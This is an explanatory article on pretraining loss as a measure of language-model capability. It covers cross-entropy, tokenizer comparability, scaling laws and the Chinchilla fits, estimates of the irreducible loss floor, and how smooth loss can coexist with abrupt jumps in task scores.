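# Pretraining loss as a measure of AI capability

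## What pretraining loss is and why it was proposed as a measure of progress

Pretraining loss is the average error that a language model makes when it predicts text. A language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word or part of a word that could come next. Developers train it by running a very large body of text through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it assigns a higher probability to the words that actually came next. The loss falls during training. It also falls from one generation of models to the next as developers add parameters, data and computing power, so some researchers treat it as a measure of how fast AI is improving.

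### Predicting the next token

The model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens before it reaches the model. Computers store text in bytes, and in plain English one byte holds one letter, space or punctuation mark. A typical token covers around four bytes, according to *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026).

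The model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, which may contain tens of thousands, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf, Sutawika and colleagues, 2024) sets out the procedure formally. A single pass through a text yields the model's prediction at every position, so scoring a document takes little compute. The evaluator looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that came next, takes the logarithms and adds them.

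The loss on one token is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. A token to which the model gave probability 1 costs nothing, probability 0.5 costs 0.69, and probability 0.001 costs 6.9. The unit is the nat. The average over a text of N tokens is the cross-entropy:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | all tokens before it)

The loss uses logarithms because the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum. Evaluators compute the average on held-out text, which was not used in training, because a model can score well on training text by memorising passages.

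A tokenizer might split the sentence "Rain fell all night." into five tokens. The probabilities below are invented, and each byte count includes any space before the word.

| Token | Bytes | Probability the model gave it | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 4 | 0.002 | 6.21 |
| fell | 5 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| all | 4 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| night | 6 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| . | 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Total | 20 | 0.000002 | 13.12 |

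The loss is 13.12 divided by 5, or 2.62 nats per token. Almost half of the total comes from the first word, because nearly any word can open a sentence. By the time the model reaches "night", it has some context to base its prediction on.

The same result can be expressed in bits per token, as perplexity, or in bits per byte. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the total loss on the sentence is 18.9 bits, or 3.8 bits per token. Perplexity is e raised to the loss in nats per token, here about 13.8, which means the model's predictions were on average roughly as uncertain as a choice among fourteen equally likely tokens. Bits per byte is the total loss in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes, here 18.9 / 20, or about 0.95.

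The figure in bits also measures how far the sentence can be compressed. A compression program that used the model's probabilities could store it in about 19 bits, compared with 160 for plain storage. If the model predicted the sentence better, the program would need fewer bits.

### Why losses from different models often cannot be compared

A second model might split the same sentence into ten shorter tokens and still give it the same overall probability, two in a million. The total loss is again 13.12 nats, but the loss per token is now 1.31 and the perplexity is 3.7. This perplexity is much lower than the first model's, even though the second model's predictions are no better. *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (Choe, Al-Rfou, Guo and colleagues, 2019) bases its conversions on the fact that a test text contains the same information however it is segmented. It calculates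 perplexity per word as 2 raised to the power of bytes per word times bits per byte, which gives about 27 for the four-word rain sentence. The same quality of prediction can therefore give a perplexity of 27, 14 or 4, depending on how the text is divided.

Vocabulary size also distorts comparisons between models. A model with more tokens to choose from has to spread its probability more widely, so it tends to have a higher perplexity per token, as Magnusson, Bhagia, Hofmann and colleagues (2023) note in *Paloma*. A model that has learned nothing and gives every token the same probability has a loss per token equal to the logarithm of its vocabulary size. Wang and colleagues compare models that read single bytes, with a vocabulary of 256, against models with a vocabulary of 49,152. If both guessed uniformly, the first kind would have a loss of 5.5 nats per token and the second 10.8.

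The usual fix is to measure loss in bits per byte, because the number of bytes in a text doesn't depend on the tokenizer. This gives the two models of the rain sentence the same score, but it only partly solves the problem. At four bytes per token, the two untrained models score 8.0 and 3.9 bits per byte, which reverses their order and still leaves a large gap between them. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) ran this test across many vocabularies. The untrained score was lowest at a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens on English web text, 504 on Hindi and 117,000 on Russian.

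The head start arises because the standard method of building tokenizers merges byte sequences that occur often into single tokens, so even an untrained model needs few bits to encode common text. Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that no metric can have all three desirable properties: that only the true distribution of text scores best, that identical predictions get identical scores, and that untrained models tie. Bits per byte has the first two. *Paloma* describes a smaller flaw in the metric. The same word can often be written as several different token sequences, but the metric counts only one of them, so a model loses credit for any probability it puts on the others.

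How to handle differences in tokenizers depends on the purpose of the comparison. *Block-Recurrent Transformers* (2022) treats the tokenizer as part of the model and holds that comparisons are valid only between models that share one. *Paloma* also prefers a single fixed vocabulary, but accepts bits per byte as the best compromise when developers have already trained their models with different ones. The problem does not arise within a family of models that share a tokenizer, and most of the evidence on how loss behaves comes from such families. It applies in full to comparisons of models released by rival companies over ten years.

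The test text matters just as much, so a loss of 2.0 means little unless one knows both the text and the tokenizer. Legal boilerplate is easier to predict than poetry, and a passage deep inside a long document is easier to predict than an opening line. The One Billion Word benchmark, on which Choe and colleagues tested their models, consists of shuffled single sentences, and 95% of its training sentences are shorter than 256 bytes. A model gets almost no context from such text, so the same model will have a higher loss on it than on whole books.

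### What the loss leaves out

Pretraining is only the first stage in making the systems that people use. All the training that follows is called post-training. It includes fine-tuning, in which developers train the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which they reward outputs that succeed at some task. Pretraining loss is measured before post-training, so it does not reflect whatever post-training adds.

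The additions can be cheap. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), the AI developer's framework for managing catastrophic risks, counted a model as dangerous if it could do certain things either immediately or after post-training costing less than 1% of the total training cost. The policy used "post-training" more broadly than usual, to include prompting and the software that lets a model use tools. Such a clause makes sense only if spending so little can noticeably change what a model can do.

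Loss is also a different kind of quantity from a benchmark score. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a marking rule, such as exam questions with an answer key, and the score is the share that the model gets right. If a question has four options and the answer is B, the model is marked correct as long as it gives B more probability than any other option. The loss on an answer also depends on how much probability the model put on replying with one of the four options and, where the answer is a phrase, on the exact wording.

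Schaeffer and Koyejo show that bits per byte can vary widely while accuracy stays the same. They scored uniform guessers with different vocabularies on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Accuracy stayed at 22.95% because the options always tied and ties went to the first option. Bits per byte on the same answers ranged from 4.34 to 10.00.

Real models are not uniform guessers, so they also tested 85 trained models that shared a design and a set of training documents but differed in their tokenizers. Across these models, the correlation between bits per byte on a benchmark's own text and the benchmark score ranged from −0.30 on school mathematics problems to +0.02 on a test of grammar. Lower loss is better, so a useful measure should have a strongly negative correlation. Noise explains some of the weakness, since scores differed between tokenizers by only 1.2 to 2.4 times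 as much as they did between repeat runs. It cannot explain all of it, because the grammar test was the least noisy of the four benchmarks and had the weakest correlation. The result is a good reason not to rank near-equal models with different tokenizers by bits per byte. It matters much less for comparing models that differ a thousandfold in scale, where the gaps in loss are far wider.

### Takeoff speed and the vertical axis

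Interest in a general measure of AI capability comes partly from a debate about takeoff speed, which is how fast AI moves from one stated level of capability to a much higher one. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* summarises the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, which measures the clock time between a system at roughly human level and one vastly more intelligent than all of humanity combined. Some critics would replace clock time with the amount of work needed to make the systems safe, which is closer to what matters but harder to measure. An economic version starts with AI that could automate 20% of economic tasks and ends with AI that could automate all of them.

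Every such definition puts time, or something like it, on the horizontal axis of a graph, and needs a measure of progress for the vertical axis. If the definition uses two fixed end points, it is enough to be able to tell when AI has reached each of them. But claims that progress is steady, speeding up, or about to jump require a quantity on which one unit means the same amount of improvement anywhere on the scale.

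Whether the rate of AI progress has doubled depends on the scale used to measure it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the July 2026 version now in force, treats a doubling of the rate of progress in "aggregate capabilities" as one sign that AI has begun to speed up its own development. The policy explains this as two years' worth of baseline progress in one year. In its example, the baseline is three times more computing power and three times better algorithms, a ninefold gain, and a doubled rate means something like an 81-fold gain. That is a doubling if progress is counted in multiples, since 81 is nine times nine. In raw units, a rise from 1 to 81 is ten times as large as a rise from 1 to 9.

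The quantity in that example is called effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the quality of the software. A report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, bases its model of takeoff on effective compute, first estimating a "capabilities distance" and then how fast developers will cover it. In the report's illustration, one operation run with 2025 software may be worth ten run with 2020 software. But effective compute describes what goes into a model, so saying that newer software is worth ten times as much requires a result that both old and new software can reach, such as a given level of loss.

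### The case for loss

Loss has several advantages as a measure of progress. It is continuous, so it reflects small improvements. If the model in the example had given "fell" a probability of 0.11 instead of 0.10, the average loss would have dropped by 0.02 nats, while the score on a test question changes only when the model's first choice changes. Loss can also keep falling, towards a floor somewhere above zero, after models answer nearly every question on a benchmark correctly and the benchmark stops being informative. Finally, it can be measured on any text the model has not trained on, so nobody has to write or grade questions.

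Above all, pretraining loss follows a more regular trend than most other quantities in AI. Researchers can fit a formula, called a scaling law, that gives the loss as a function of model size and training data, and use it to predict a model's loss before building it.

There is also a theoretical argument for using pretraining loss to measure progress. To give a high probability to the last line of a calculation, the next move in a chess record or the diagnosis at the end of a case report, a model must either have memorised it or have some way of working it out. A long tradition in computer science therefore treats intelligence as prediction or, equivalently, compression. Schaeffer and Koyejo trace this tradition to the 1960s and to Ray Solomonoff and Andrey Kolmogorov, who formalised the preference for the shortest description of the data. Schaeffer and Koyejo conjecture that the tradition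 is right only for models already close to the true distribution of text. For models further away, they suggest, intelligence is the ability to tell a correct continuation from a plausible wrong one, and a model can compress text better without improving at that. So far the evidence for this conjecture comes from models that differ in their tokenizers, which is narrow support for such a general claim.

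Even a smooth measure can mislead about how fast models are improving. If three generations of a model have perplexities of 20, 10 and 5, the second improvement is half the size of the first in perplexity, but both are 0.69 nats in loss. The mathematics doesn't determine which description is right, and the choice matters a good deal in the dispute over takeoff.

The underlying difficulty is that people care about a model's abilities rather than its loss. They want models that write working programs or find errors in proofs, and they worry about models that can break into computer networks. A fall from 2.0 to 1.9 nats is useful to them only once somebody has established what a model at 1.9 can do that a model at 2.0 cannot.

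## How loss falls with scale and where its floor lies

The losses of language models lie close to a simple curve when plotted against scale. The slope of the curve shows how much improvement a developer can expect from a given increase in resources. Researchers know far less about the level at which the curve flattens out, which determines how much improvement is left.

### Power laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss follows a power law in each of three quantities, as long as the other two are not holding the model back: parameters, training tokens, and compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. For a model with N parameters it looks like this:

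loss = (N₀ / N)^α

The exponent α sets how fast the loss falls, and N₀ is a constant. The exponents were about 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data, so doubling the model's size cut the loss by about 5% and doubling the data cut it by about 6%. Some of the trends spanned more than seven orders of magnitude. The network's depth and width had little effect within a wide range.

A fit to results from GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model OpenAI released in 2020, gives an N₀ of 147 trillion and an exponent of 0.070. The predicted loss is then 2.30 nats per token at one billion parameters, 1.96 at ten billion and 1.67 at a hundred billion. Each tenfold increase removes 15% of the remaining loss. The formula can't hold at every scale, because its predicted loss reaches 1 nat at 147 trillion parameters and then keeps falling towards zero. A loss of zero would require the model to predict every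 next word with certainty, and no text is that predictable. For example, if a letter begins "My sister's name is", those words don't determine the name that follows.

Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, added a constant to the formula:

loss = L∞ + (x₀ / x)^α

"Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling" studied transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, trained on images, video and mathematics problems. It fitted their loss with L(x) = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α, where x can be parameters, data or compute. The constant L∞ is the irreducible loss, or floor, and the other term is the reducible loss. For 32-by-32-pixel images, the fit was 2.20 + (N/63)^−0.13 nats per token, where N is the number of parameters. A model with a billion parameters would have a loss of about 2.32, of which 0.12 is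 reducible.

They checked each floor by estimating it twice, once from the trend in model size and once from the trend in compute. The two estimates usually agreed well, at 2.20 and 2.21 for these images. They agreed poorly for mathematics problems, at 0.28 and 0.14, which may be due to a training setting that hurts performance early on and helps it later. For language, they could not make a meaningful estimate of the floor, even with the results from GPT-3. A floor appears as a bend in a line that is otherwise straight on logarithmic axes, and in 2020 the line for language was still almost straight.

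### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put model size and data into a single formula with a floor:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the floor, A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited data. The DeepMind team trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then chose the five constants that brought the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses closest together, using a penalty that limits the influence of outliers. This gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

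The formula usually goes by the name Chinchilla, after the model the team built to test their conclusions. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For these values, the formula gives a size term of 0.08 and a data term of 0.16, for a reducible loss of about 0.25 and a total loss of 1.94 nats per token.

The formula was meant to help developers divide a fixed compute budget between model size and data. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so for a given amount of compute, a larger model leaves less for data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best split by replacing D with the compute divided by 6N, which leaves a formula in N alone, and then setting its slope to zero. The best N grows as compute to the power β/(α+β), and the best D as compute to the power α/(α+β). With the constants above, these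 powers are 0.45 and 0.55. They are close because α and β are close, so a developer who doubles the size of the model should roughly double the data too.

Kaplan and colleagues had earlier concluded that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73 and the best amount of data as compute to the power 0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer following their rule would make the model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much data. Under the Chinchilla constants, the developer would make the model 2.8 times as large and use 3.5 times as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, links the older rule to the development of very large models such as GPT-3. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters, but Hoffmann and colleagues used their formula to project that the best size for the same compute budget was 40 billion.

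A developer can lower loss without using more compute by dividing it better between model size and training data. A chart of loss against compute for models released over several years therefore reflects better planning as well as increases in compute, which complicates the use of loss as a measure of progress.

### What ten times the compute buys

If a developer always divides the budget in the best way, the size term and the data term shrink at the same rate. Both fall as compute to the power −αβ/(α+β), or −0.154 with the original constants. Ten to the power −0.154 is 0.70, so ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 30%. The floor stays where it is. Starting from a reducible loss of 0.25, the formula gives these figures:

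| Compute | Reducible loss | Total loss | Fall in total loss from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.250 | 1.940 | |
| 10× | 0.176 | 1.866 | 3.8% |
| 100× | 0.123 | 1.813 | 2.8% |
| 1,000× | 0.087 | 1.777 | 2.0% |

The first tenfold increase therefore removes 30% of the reducible loss but only about 4% of the total. Each further tenfold increase removes another 30% of the remaining reducible loss, but a smaller percentage of the total each time. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute.

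The floor also explains why the exponents published in 2020 were much smaller than those published in 2022. With unlimited data, the Chinchilla formula gives a loss of 2.46 at 100 million parameters and 2.04 at one billion. A power law without a floor, fitted to those two points, has an exponent of 0.08, close to the 0.076 of Kaplan and colleagues. The match is partly luck, since the texts and tokenizers were different. Between one and ten billion parameters, however, the formula's loss falls only from 2.04 to 1.85, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.04. A power law without a floor can therefore fit small models well and still predict too low a loss for large ones.

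### The refit

The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 turned out to be unreliable. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed part of the original data from plots in the 2022 paper and refitted the same formula. They found that the published constants fitted the reconstructed data badly and disagreed with the results of two other methods Hoffmann and colleagues had used to find the best model size. The published margins of error were also implausibly narrow. The new fit raised the estimated floor from 1.69 to 1.82.

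*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to models trained on C4, a public collection of cleaned web text, and required α and β to be equal. The fitted floor was 1.87. The last column of the table shows the loss the formula gives with each set of constants for a model with Chinchilla's size and data.

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
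| Original, 2022 | 1.69 | 406 | 0.34 | 411 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Refit, 2024 | 1.82 | 482 | 0.35 | 2,085 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| C4 text, 2023 | 1.87 | 521 | 0.35 | 1,488 | 0.35 | 0.16 |

The refit changed the slope only slightly. Ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 30% under the original constants and by about a third under the other two sets. The estimated amount of reducible loss changed more. The refit raised the floor by 0.13 nats, or 8%, which cut the estimated reducible loss of a Chinchilla-sized model by more than a third. The model's predicted total loss moved much less, from 1.94 to 1.97. The fit estimates total loss more reliably because the training runs measure it directly, while the floor is an extrapolation to a model of unlimited size with unlimited data.

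*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes the original data well when fitted to all of it. When the formula was fitted only to smaller training runs, its predictions for larger ones got worse as the gap in compute grew. The floor is the loss the formula predicts at infinite scale, infinitely far beyond any run in the data, so it deserves the least trust of the formula's constants.

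### Entropy and divergence

The two-part formula has a counterpart in information theory that doesn't depend on any fit. Suppose that after some stretch of text, the true probability that the next token is t is p(t), and that the model gives it q(t). The loss on that token is −ln q(t), which can be written as −ln p(t) + ln(p(t)/q(t)). Averaging over all the tokens that could come next gives:

Σ p(t) × (−ln q(t)) = Σ p(t) × (−ln p(t)) + Σ p(t) × ln(p(t)/q(t))

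The left side is the expected loss. The sum of p(t) × (−ln p(t)) is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the text is and does not depend on the model. The remaining sum is the KL divergence from the true probabilities to the model's. It is zero when the model's probabilities are exactly right and positive otherwise. Averaging over all contexts shows that the loss on a whole body of text also equals entropy plus KL divergence.

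Suppose somebody in a story tosses a fair coin and the next word is "heads" or "tails". The entropy of that word is 0.693 nats, which is the lowest expected loss any model can reach. A model that gives "heads" a probability of 0.8 and "tails" 0.2 has an expected loss of 0.916 nats. The extra 0.223 is the divergence, which a better model could reduce to zero.

If the floor equals the entropy, the reducible loss is the divergence, which shows how much the model still has to learn about the text. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) makes this more precise for calibrated models, meaning those for which tokens given a probability of 70%, for example, come next 70% of the time. For such a model, the reducible loss is exactly the information about the next token that is in the context but missing from the model's prediction. A model that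 always predicted the overall frequency of each token, whatever the context, would be perfectly calibrated, but its predictions would leave out nearly all of this information.

They also tested whether real models nearly meet this condition by fitting corrections that adjust a model's probabilities without seeing the text. Across 45 public models, the corrections lowered the loss by less than 0.34%. This suggests that a model's reducible loss comes mostly from things it has not learned and only slightly from overconfidence or underconfidence. It does not prove that the models are calibrated, because the test can miss errors that its corrections are too simple to repair.

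In practice, nobody can observe the true probabilities. Almost every long passage occurs only once, so there is no way to count what usually follows it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated the entropy of English by asking people to guess the next letter. Researchers now estimate it by extrapolating from the losses of trained models.

### Where the exponents come from

The formulas so far describe data but don't explain why loss should follow a power law or why the exponent has the value it does. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) derives the exponent for training data from two properties of the text. The derivation covers the case where the model is large enough that data is the only limit.

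Words far apart in a text tell you less about each other than words close together. The correlation between tokens n positions apart falls roughly as n^(−c), for some exponent c. A model can use a correlation only if it is detectable in the training data, and in a sample of D tokens the random noise is about 1/√D. The model can therefore use earlier tokens only up to the distance at which the correlation falls below the noise. Setting n^(−c) equal to D^(−1/2) gives that distance, which grows as D^(1/(2c)).

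The other property is how much a longer context helps. The entropy of the next token, given the previous n tokens, falls towards its final value as n^−h, for some exponent h. Substituting the usable distance for n gives the result:

loss − final entropy ∝ D^(−h/(2c))

More data lets the model use context from further back, which makes the next token more predictable. The derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to use the context within its reach, so that most of the remaining loss comes from context still out of reach. Cagnetta and colleagues checked this assumption on contexts of up to 12 tokens and found that the loss there settled faster than the overall trend.

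They measured both exponents on TinyStories, a collection of short stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. For TinyStories, h was 0.325 and c was 0.88, which predicts a data exponent of 0.185 ± 0.013. For WikiText, h was 0.265 and c was 0.94, which predicts 0.141 ± 0.025. So ten times the data should cut the loss by 35% on TinyStories and 28% on WikiText. They then trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models from scratch on samples of different sizes. The measured slopes matched the predictions within the margins of error over most of the range on TinyStories and all of it on WikiText.

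This is the best available evidence that the slope of the curve is a property of language as well as of neural networks. However, the entropy exponent comes from the losses of trained models, so the prediction doesn't rest on the text alone. The usable distance in the experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, while current systems read more than 100,000 at a time and train on trillions. The derivation also doesn't cover model size. There are other explanations of the power law, including the quanta theory, which attributes it to many separate skills.

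The predicted exponents are also only about half the size of the data exponents in the Chinchilla fits, which run from 0.28 to 0.37. Part of the reason may be that the texts differ, since the theory predicts a separate exponent for each text. Another reason is that Cagnetta and colleagues compare curves without subtracting a floor, which makes exponents smaller, as it did in 2020. Their theory explains how quickly the loss falls over the range they tested, but it doesn't give a value for the floor.

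### Is the fitted floor the entropy of text?

Henighan and colleagues state the assumption needed to equate the loss floor with the entropy of the text. A transformer given unlimited data, and then unlimited size and compute, would have to be able to match the distribution of the text exactly. The divergence between the two distributions would then shrink to zero, and the remaining loss would be the entropy.

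The usual objection is that a scaling law describes one type of model, trained in one way on one body of text, and that its floor is only the level this setup approaches. If transformers make some errors that no amount of scale would remove, the fitted floor includes those errors as well as the randomness in the text. The true entropy would then be lower than the fitted floor, and a better design could reach a loss below that floor.

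Matthew Barnett, a researcher who has used the Chinchilla formula to forecast AI progress, accepts that the formula's irreducible loss is not guaranteed to equal the entropy of the language. He argues that they are equal if the class of models is rich enough, because one can define the entropy of a language as the limit that better and better predictors approach. He concedes that actual transformers probably don't meet this condition, for instance because they can read only a limited amount of context.

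The floor's dependence on the text is consistent with interpreting it as entropy, because every body of text has its own entropy. Language in general therefore has no single floor, and researchers can't use a fit to web pages to determine how close models are to the limit on scientific papers.

The dependence on context is a more serious problem. A model that reads at most n tokens cannot have a lower loss than the entropy given n tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues found that on Wikipedia text, the gap between that entropy and its limit as n grows falls as n^−0.265, so halving the gap takes about 14 times more context. If this rate continued over long documents, a developer could lower the floor noticeably by extending the context, without changing the size of the model or the data. However, the rate comes from distances of a few dozen tokens, so it is weak evidence about long documents.

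The evidence on architecture is more favourable to Barnett. Cagnetta and colleagues trained several kinds of transformer and Mamba, a network with a different design, on the same stories. As the training data grew, the losses at each short context length converged on the same curve. If each design had its own permanent errors, the losses should have converged on different curves. The result supports the entropy interpretation for short contexts, where its conditions are easiest to meet.

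Henighan and colleagues also argue that their formula for images holds even when the reducible loss is very small. This support is weaker than it seems, because any error that models never eliminate would be part of the constant, and the formula would fit equally well. The clearest evidence that an estimated floor is too high would be a model whose loss falls below it.

### How uncertain the floor is

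Ravanbakhsh and colleagues earlier used a floor of 0.437 nats per byte for C4. GLM-4.5-Base, a publicly available model, has a loss of 0.417 on C4 text, and DeepSeek-V3-Base has 0.430, both below that floor. These models may have seen some of the text in training, which would make their losses too low, so the evidence isn't conclusive. But it shows how easily a fitted floor can end up above the losses real models achieve.

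To reduce this problem, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues built a new test set from web pages collected in August 2026, after most of the models had finished training. They fitted the losses of 28 groups of similar models from five families, letting each family approach the floor at its own rate but requiring all five to share the same floor. The best-fitting floor was 0.317 nats per byte. At about four bytes per token, this is 1.27 nats per token, well below the Chinchilla figures, although the text and tokenizers are different.

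They then tried other values for the floor, refitted everything else each time, and kept the values that matched the data almost as well as the best fit. These ran from 0.260 to 0.352. They cut the range off at 0.334 because DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base already reaches that loss on the same pages, and no model's loss can be lower than the entropy. They call this a sensitivity range because the assumptions behind a confidence interval don't hold here. The range also assumes the general form of the curve. When they compared a single power law with a sum of two, both predicted the losses of existing models about equally well, and a different formula could put the floor somewhere else.

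The range is wide relative to the reducible loss, though it seems narrow relative to the total loss. The table uses the example of a model with a loss of 0.36 nats per byte, slightly better than DeepSeek-V3-Base at 0.366. It shows the model's reducible loss under three assumptions about the floor, and how much of that loss a successor would remove by reaching 0.334.

| Assumed floor | Reducible loss at 0.36 | Share of total loss | Reducible loss removed by reaching 0.334 |
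|---|---|---|---|
| 0.260 | 0.100 | 28% | 26% |
| 0.317 | 0.043 | 12% | 61% |
| 0.334 | 0.026 | 7% | 100% |

The reducible loss varies almost fourfold across the range of floors. With the lowest floor, the improvement from 0.36 to 0.334 is modest, and most of the reducible loss remains. With the middle floor, the same improvement removes more than half of the reducible loss. The highest floor would mean that DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base predicts web text as well as any model could, which is very hard to believe, so that row is best read as an upper limit on the floor.

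The same uncertainty affects forecasts. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues calculated how large two models would have to be before averaging their predictions worked better than training one model twice the size on the same data. For one model family, the answer ranged from 2.9 trillion to 1,600 trillion parameters each, depending only on the value used for the floor.

Losses of 0.36 and 0.334 nats per byte differ by 0.026 wherever the floor lies, because subtraction cancels it. But any claim about what fraction of the gap to the floor remains, or how fast models are closing it, depends on where the floor is. Such claims matter because the last part of the reducible loss may be valuable. Henighan and colleagues found that image models kept getting better at classification after their loss had nearly stopped falling.

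## How a smooth average can hide abrupt changes in ability

Scores on particular tasks don't always follow the smooth trend of the average loss. On some tasks, models of very different sizes all score at chance, but a larger model gets most questions right. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They argued that nobody can predict such an ability simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models. Their definition is based on model scale, but *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) also reports thresholds in pretraining loss.

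Several mechanisms could make scores jump while the average loss falls smoothly, and they differ in how much warning a developer would get.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Suppose a task requires a 20-token answer that counts only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^20.

| Probability of getting each token right | Loss per token of the answer | Expected number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
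|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 4.0 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 2.0 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 1.0 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.2 | 82% |

The loss falls by 0.118 nats between the first two rows, and the success rate rises by 11 percentage points. Between the last two rows, the success rate rises by 46 points even though the loss falls by only 0.041 nats. The model changes gradually, but its success rate on an answer of L tokens is e^(−L × loss), which stays near zero until the loss is small compared with 1/L and then climbs quickly.

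In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that scoring rules of this kind can account for reported cases of emergence. They tested the idea on four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. After seeing two worked examples, the models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. When only exact answers counted, performance on four- or five-digit answers jumped as model size increased. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. On this measure, performance improved smoothly with model size.

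If the explanation is right, small models should have a low but nonzero success rate. A short test can't reliably detect such a low rate, because a model that gets one question in a thousand right has a 90% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions. Schaeffer and colleagues generated more questions and found that every model in the family scored above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as p^L does.

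"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined published results from BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two metrics: exact string match, and multiple-choice marking based only on the model's first choice. The jumps disappeared when the paper rescored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, which for a question with two outcomes is the squared gap between 1 and the probability given to the correct one. A few results will also look abrupt by chance, because at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families give some 88,000 combinations.

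Schaeffer and colleagues also created apparent jumps on purpose. Small networks that compress and reconstruct photographs make steadily smaller errors as they grow. When the researchers counted only the images whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly as the networks grew.

These tests show that a scoring rule can produce apparent emergence, and that it probably did so in many published cases. As Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, they don't show that it always does. Four models are too few to trace the shape of a curve. The largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next, so the arithmetic results can't rule out a sharp bend between the two.

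The jump can still matter, because users often need the whole answer to be right, so a gradual improvement in the model can abruptly change what people can use it for. A five-digit sum with a wrong first digit is four-fifths correct by edit distance, but it is off by at least ten thousand. *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory, compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump rises steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply as that height approaches one metre. Long chains of reasoning have the same structure, since one wrong step can ruin everything after it.

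### Opposing trends that cancel

A score can also stay flat because gains on some questions offset losses on others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends checking a claim of emergence on separate subsets of the data and with different metrics and prompts.

In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) tested 56 language models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU and sorted the questions into ten groups by difficulty. They measured difficulty by the probability that models below the scale at which performance jumps gave to the correct option. On hard questions, performance first got worse with scale and then improved. On easy questions, it improved, got worse and then improved again. The invented scores below show how two such trends can add up to a plateau followed by a jump.

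| Model | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| Medium | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Large | 52 | 28 | 40 |
| Very large | 72 | 48 | 60 |

Wu and Lo suggest that a larger model might do worse on a hard question because it has learned to solve an easier problem that resembles the real one. One MMLU question asks where, according to the second law of thermodynamics, heat *doesn't* flow from. Smaller models gave the correct option, "cold to hot without external energy", an average probability of 18%, the lowest of the four. They gave 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be correct without the "doesn't". But overlooking the "doesn't" can't explain why they also gave 29% to another wrong option, so the example is only suggestive.

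Wu and Lo offer double descent as an explanation for the results on the easy questions. In double descent, error on new data falls as models grow, rises once they are complex enough to fit the noise in their training data, and falls again in still larger models. This explanation is less convincing for language models, because it concerns models that fit their training data almost perfectly, and language models don't come close to zero loss on pretraining text. Sorting the questions by small models' results may also explain part of the observed pattern, since it guarantees that small models score low on the hard group.

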